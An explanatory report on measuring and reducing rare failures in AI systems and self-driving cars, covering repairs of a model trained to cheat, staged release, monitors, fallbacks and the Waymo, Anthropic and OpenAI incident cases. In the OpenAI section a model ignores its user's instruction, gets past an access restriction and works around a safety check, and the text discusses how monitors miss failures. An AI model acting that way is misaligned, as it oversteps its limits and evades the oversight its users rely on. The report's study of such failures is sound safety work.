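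Repairs also damaged the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its recorded cheating answers less likely, reduced its cheating rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any method. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, and its accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 39.5%. GRPO on its own left the model cheating 74.8% of the time, because it got so few hinted questions right that most groups contained no good answer to learn from. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand fixed this but lowered accuracy. With PEARL, the model cheated on 1.6% of questions and its accuracy without hints was 49.7%, still below the 53.8% it had before the researchers introduced the fault.

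He and colleagues also studied a fault with no particular trigger. They trained gpt-oss-20b on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Because there was no trigger to target, they used general safety examples to repair the model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8%, 6.3% and under 2%, respectively.

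PEARL's initial advantage over GRPO in this experiment depended on starting both with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Without it, GRPO scored 0.25% and PEARL 0.13%, a difference of about one answer in a test of 800. The evidence that PEARL's repairs last longer is stronger.

None of these results show that PEARL can remove a fault as rare as the example agent's. After PEARL, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered fewer than 120 of the cheating test's 200 questions without the hint, so a rate of 2% means about two questions. The faulty model also cheated often enough to supply plenty of examples. To use PEARL on a plan that appears once in 10,000 answers, a developer would first have to collect many such plans, perhaps by altering the model to make them common.

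### Narrowing the permitted uses

A developer can also avoid a failure without teaching the system anything, by refusing the tasks on which it fails. If the refused tasks make up a share s of use and contain a share f of the failures, the failure rate on the remaining tasks is

p · (1 − f) / (1 − s)

If the example agent refused every task that involves a folder name with a line break, it would turn away 1 task in 100,000 and avoid all the failures of that kind. To avoid the occasional bad plan the same way, the developer would have to make it refuse all disk-space requests, which are a tenth of its work. If the cause is unknown and the developer refuses a tenth of tasks that contains a tenth of the failures, the failure rate on the remaining tasks stays the same. Refusing a small share of tasks cuts the failure rate tenfold only if that share contains about 90% of the failures.

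Self-driving companies can restrict use by choosing where their cars drive. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo's cars can't go to every part of a city and that people in remote centres are more involved than passengers might expect, though he said he had no detailed knowledge of Waymo's operations. Restrictions are harder to enforce on a general software agent because people can phrase the same request in many ways, and the program that filters requests will make mistakes of its own.

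### Hard limits on actions

Hard limits restrict what the agent can do, whatever the request. An operator might let it delete only folders named in the task, or cap the number of files it can delete at once. Such limits also protect against failure modes nobody has found, as long as those failures lead to the restricted action.

Other limits make failures less harmful instead of less frequent. The operator could configure the file system to keep every deleted folder for 30 days. The agent would still delete the wrong folder about 10 times a day, but users who noticed in time could restore it. This can turn a rare, irreversible loss into a small, repairable one, for which an average failure rate is a useful measure.

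Limits have gaps too. A rule against deleting folders doesn't stop the agent from overwriting their contents or running another program that deletes them. A stricter rule that permits deleting only the folders a user names would block the whole task if someone asked the agent to free up space without naming any. The program that enforces the limits can also have the same fault as the agent. If it stores the permitted folders one name per line, a line break in a name could make it treat one folder as two and permit the wrong deletion.

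### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification on every possible input, including those that occur once in a billion uses. The proof doesn't become weaker as failures become rarer, which makes formal verification attractive for small programs that enforce limits.

Machine-checked proof works for programs of moderate size. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues describe such a proof for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. A program that checks each deletion against a list of permitted folders could be much shorter. Its proof would have to specify how folder names work, including names with line breaks, and would be useless if the agent could delete files without going through the program.

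Mathematical methods short of a complete proof have also helped with larger programs. Ladkin reports that good practice at the time left fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. Praxis, a company known for such methods, recorded 0.22 defects per 1,000 lines in a 27,000-line helicopter landing system (about six defects) and 0.04 per 1,000 in a 100,000-line smart card project (about four). Ladkin concludes that mathematical methods can eliminate whole classes of errors but can't justify claims of extremely low failure rates for complete systems.

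Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of networks with 300 hidden neurons each, built for a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Later tools can handle some networks with millions of parameters, though many language models have billions. These tools usually prove narrow claims, such as that no sufficiently small change to a particular image will alter the network's answer.

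Size is one difficulty. Another is that, to prove the example agent never deletes a folder its user wants to keep, someone would have to define mathematically what the user wants. Proving that the agent deletes only folders on an approved list is much more realistic, but the agent could still choose the wrong folder from that list.

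## What reaches users despite testing, and how is it caught?

Repairs, refusals and hard limits do not prevent every failure, and users will eventually encounter those that remain. A developer can still reduce the harm by releasing a system gradually, monitoring what it does and stopping it quickly when it fails. How well this works depends on how many failures occur before someone notices one, and how many more occur before the developer can respond.

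### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a new version handles a small share of real tasks while the old version handles the rest. If nothing goes wrong, the developer raises the share. Engineers call the first group of users a canary group.

Suppose the example agent's developer gives a new version 1% of the traffic. The new version does 10,000 tasks a day and takes one damaging action every ten days on average. The stage has to last 30 days for the developer to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 60 days if the monitor catches only half of all failures.

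| Share of traffic | Failures a day | Time for a 95% chance of a failure | Further failures if the developer takes two days to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 30 days | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 days | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 hours | 20 |

A small stage helps because fewer failures happen while the developer investigates and withdraws the agent. It doesn't reduce the amount of use needed to find a failure, which is 300,000 tasks in every row, or the number of failures that happen before one is caught. A monitor that catches half of all failures catches its first after two failures on average, whether those take 20 days or five hours.

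Staged release is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If an update makes the agent fail once in 1,000 tasks, the 1% stage produces about 10 failures on the first day. But if an update only doubles the failure rate, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the developer needs about 1.1 million tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even with a perfect monitor and an exactly known failure rate for the old version. Collecting that many tasks at 1% of traffic takes nearly four months, and a developer who retrains the agent every week would replace each version long before then.

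The choice of early users also matters. Suppose the agent has 5,000 equally active customers, and only 50 of them have scanners that put line breaks in folder names. If the developer picks 50 customers at random for the first stage, there is a 60% chance that none of them has such a scanner. If none does, the fault can't appear, however long the stage lasts. Giving the new version 1% of every customer's tasks avoids this problem, although customers may object to having two versions work on their files.

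### What a live monitor looks for

Some monitors flag an input as unfamiliar when it lies too far from the training data or when the model has too little confidence in its answer. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested this with an image classifier and pictures from a different collection. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, a simple check of the classifier's confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while their improved method missed 4.3%.

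A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 50,000 false alarms a day for the example agent. This kind of monitor also doesn't help catch the agent's occasional bad plan, because that plan appears in answers to ordinary disk-space requests.

Other monitors score the output, usually with a second model that checks an answer or a proposed action before it takes effect. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested such a filter on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% with it. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 3,800 more of the example agent's tasks refused each day. Anthropic reported a false-refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor in 2026, which would be 500 tasks a day. These figures describe attacks on a known list of forbidden topics. Accidental damage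 is harder to specify, so a monitor for it may well do worse.

Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks everything an agent has done in a session for signs that it is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

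OpenAI hasn't published this monitor's detection or false-alarm rates. The closest figures come from Mohl and colleagues, whose better model grader missed 30% of cases of one flaw even when it had the complete record of an agent's work.

False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If a monitor checks every step and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it interrupts 2% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks, assuming its errors are independent. A developer can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more failures.

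### Handing over to something safer

After an alarm, the system needs a fallback. It might stop, ask the user, refer the case to a person or hand control to a simpler program. The example agent could move a folder to a holding area instead of deleting it.

Let d be the share of failures the monitor catches, and h the chance that the fallback also fails on one of those. Let a be the share of tasks that cause a false alarm, and g the chance that the fallback does damage on one of those. The failure rate with the monitor and fallback is then about

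p · [(1 − d) + d · h] + a · g

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures and refers them to human reviewers, who let a fifth of them through. Of the 10 failures a day, the monitor misses 1 and the reviewers approve 1.8. But the monitor also refers 1% of ordinary tasks, or 10,000 a day. If the reviewers make a damaging mistake on 1 in 1,000 of these, they add 10 failures, for a total of 12.8, which is more than the 10 the agent would have caused on its own. A holding area is a better fallback because moving a folder there by mistake does little harm.

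Cars have no equally harmless option, since stopping in traffic can be dangerous too. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the self-driving taxi company Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its cars might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, which was not a strong enough response.

A fallback can also fail on the same case that confused the system. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove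 past the bus. Nobody was hit. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

A monitor also catches fewer failures when it shares the agent's blind spots. Suppose half of the example agent's 10 daily failures come from misreading line breaks and half from bad plans. A monitor that misreads line breaks the same way might catch 90% of the bad plans but none of the other failures. It would then catch 45% of all failures and leave 5.5 a day. Adding a second monitor with the same blind spot would only reduce that to 5.05.

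A developer who counted only the alarms would conclude that line breaks cause no trouble. Comparing folder lists from before and after each task would be a better second check, as long as the comparison program reads line breaks correctly.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out, which the older feature had not caused before.

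Waymo's filing doesn't describe the tests that the August release had passed. Waymo's monitoring of its cars on the road recorded the first known case on 22 September, but Waymo only later connected it to the fault. Media reports led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms.

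Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA official Topka (2025). The district's letter had also asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, saying its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

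In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for the school bus violations had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

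The fix may have worked even if most incidents came after it, because the fault had only about eight weeks to cause incidents before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count covered 32 school weeks afterwards and 60% of the incidents fell in those weeks, the weekly number would have fallen by more than 60%. Some later incidents may also have had a different cause, as the one in January suggests. But a fix that removed only 60% of violations would still leave a lot of dangerous driving.

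Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate the rates that would settle this. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The number of encounters is also vague. Waymo's chief safety officer claimed "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026), without separating buses with their stop arms out from the rest.

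If that meant 5,000 encounters a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be one per 3,000 encounters. The true rate of violations at stopped buses was almost certainly higher, because many violations bring no citation and many encounters don't require a car to stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, which gives one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate isn't very useful, because the cars cover most of their miles with no school bus in sight.

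Crash rates are much better documented. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

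The first row implies about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. A count of 3 is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% range, about 9, is far below 58. The total distance is now close to the 275 million miles that a zero-failure test of the human fatality rate would require. However, Waymo's table groups deaths with serious injuries, so it can't replace such a test.

Waymo did the comparison itself, using crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and a method similar to the one in its peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The human benchmarks exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also count the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about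 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that no comparison is perfect, but these adjustments are too small to explain the whole difference between its crash rates and the human benchmarks.

None of the violations linked to the school-bus fault ended in a collision, so the fault had no effect on Waymo's excellent crash record. Other faults have also surfaced in particular situations. A month after the recall for flooded roads, Waymo began another because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

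In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman says two fixes have apparently failed and asks how outsiders can trust the next one. Waymo could answer by reporting how many times its cars encounter stopped school buses. By the zero-failure formula, 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate was below 1 in 10,000. At 5,000 encounters a week, reaching that number would take six weeks.

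### Degraded answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's computer systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the model itself had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks did not reveal the bugs, and neither did releasing changes to canary groups first.

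The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

On 25 August, a faulty setting began to insert wrong characters into some answers, such as Thai or Chinese text in reply to an English question. New code released at about the same time exposed an older fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips. This fault sometimes discarded the most probable next word, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the fault since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, which it removed because it thought it had fixed the cause.

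The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, making it 800 times as common as the example agent's failures. It escaped notice because most of the affected answers were not obviously wrong. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and that the company's evaluations were too noisy.

Suppose a misrouted question was 10 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer. A benchmark run through the live service would then score 0.08 points lower. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points from chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers would need nearly 4 million questions for each version.

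Users noticed the problems first, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

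Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix to its partners' services two weeks later. It withdrew the other changes, added a test for unexpected characters and switched to a more exact method of choosing words. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service.

Outsiders can use Anthropic's figures to calculate how often requests hit the routing bug, but not how often users got a bad answer. They can calculate neither for the other two bugs, because Anthropic didn't give the overall share of requests that hit them.

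The share also varied between customers. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

The OpenAI model that led to the new monitor could work on a task by itself for very long periods. OpenAI first let a limited number of its own staff use it, under supervision. The model had gone through evaluations before then, but OpenAI acknowledges that these didn't capture the unwanted behaviour that followed.

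In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked for a public submission, and the model followed those instead, getting past a restriction meant to prevent outside access. Earlier models had given up when they reached that restriction. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already copied the method.

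In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a safety check stopped it, it worked around the check and openly described what it was doing. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these.

OpenAI then built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, added the monitor and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. To test the safeguards, it replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. After the test, it restored limited access.

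The replay is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI could replay only tasks on which someone had noticed misbehaviour, so the test left out failures that nobody had noticed. The model also didn't always repeat the same misbehaviour. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so its low severity may have been partly luck.

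OpenAI did not publish the number of incidents, sessions or hours of use, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from before or after the changes. It reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed, but the upper limit this puts on the failure rate depends on the unpublished number of sessions. If the safeguards missed nothing serious, 100 independent sessions would rule out a rate above about 3% per session with 95% confidence, and 10,000 would rule out a rate above about 0.03%.

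### What incident reports miss

People can report only the harm they notice. Suppose a third of the users who lose a folder to the example agent notice within a month, and a tenth of those report it. The agent's 300 damaging actions a month then lead to 10 reports. If 1 task in a million leads a user to report the agent by mistake for a folder they moved themselves, the developer will also get 30 false reports. The developer would see 40 complaints in 30 million tasks, most of them groundless, and might reasonably dismiss them.

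When an agent wrongly deletes folders, users may notice the loss of the most valuable ones last, such as old records they open once a year. By then they may not remember the agent's task, and any 30-day period for restoring deleted folders will be over. In Anthropic's case, a slightly worse answer from a misrouted request was harder to recognise as a fault than Thai characters in an English answer, because it looked like an ordinary mistake by the model.

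The number of reports can also change when the failure rate doesn't. News coverage encourages people to look for a problem and report it, so school officials who have read about Waymo may check their bus cameras more carefully. Some of the violations recorded after Waymo's fix might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Districts without bus cameras may record almost no violations.

Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news stories and voluntary reports. Developers can use them to learn that a kind of failure exists and turn the entries into tests. But the databases rarely include how many times a product was used without an incident, so they usually aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. A product with 20 entries and a billion uses may be far safer than one with two entries and 10,000 uses. Waymo's crash rates can be calculated because the company must report its crashes and also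 publishes its mileage. But the crash reports don't cover a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anything.

Companies also choose much of what outsiders learn. Waymo had to file its recall report, but Anthropic and OpenAI decided whether to publish their accounts and which figures to include, and both wrote them after taking corrective measures. A company that never looks for such failures, or finds them and says nothing, will have a cleaner public record than one that investigates and publishes, so ranking companies by known incidents can reward poor monitoring.

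A regulator with two separate lists of incidents could use capture-recapture to estimate roughly how many incidents are on neither list, though the estimate would probably be low. For incidents involving school buses, the lists might come from Waymo's driving records and the buses' cameras. The citations wouldn't work as a separate list because they probably came from the same cameras.
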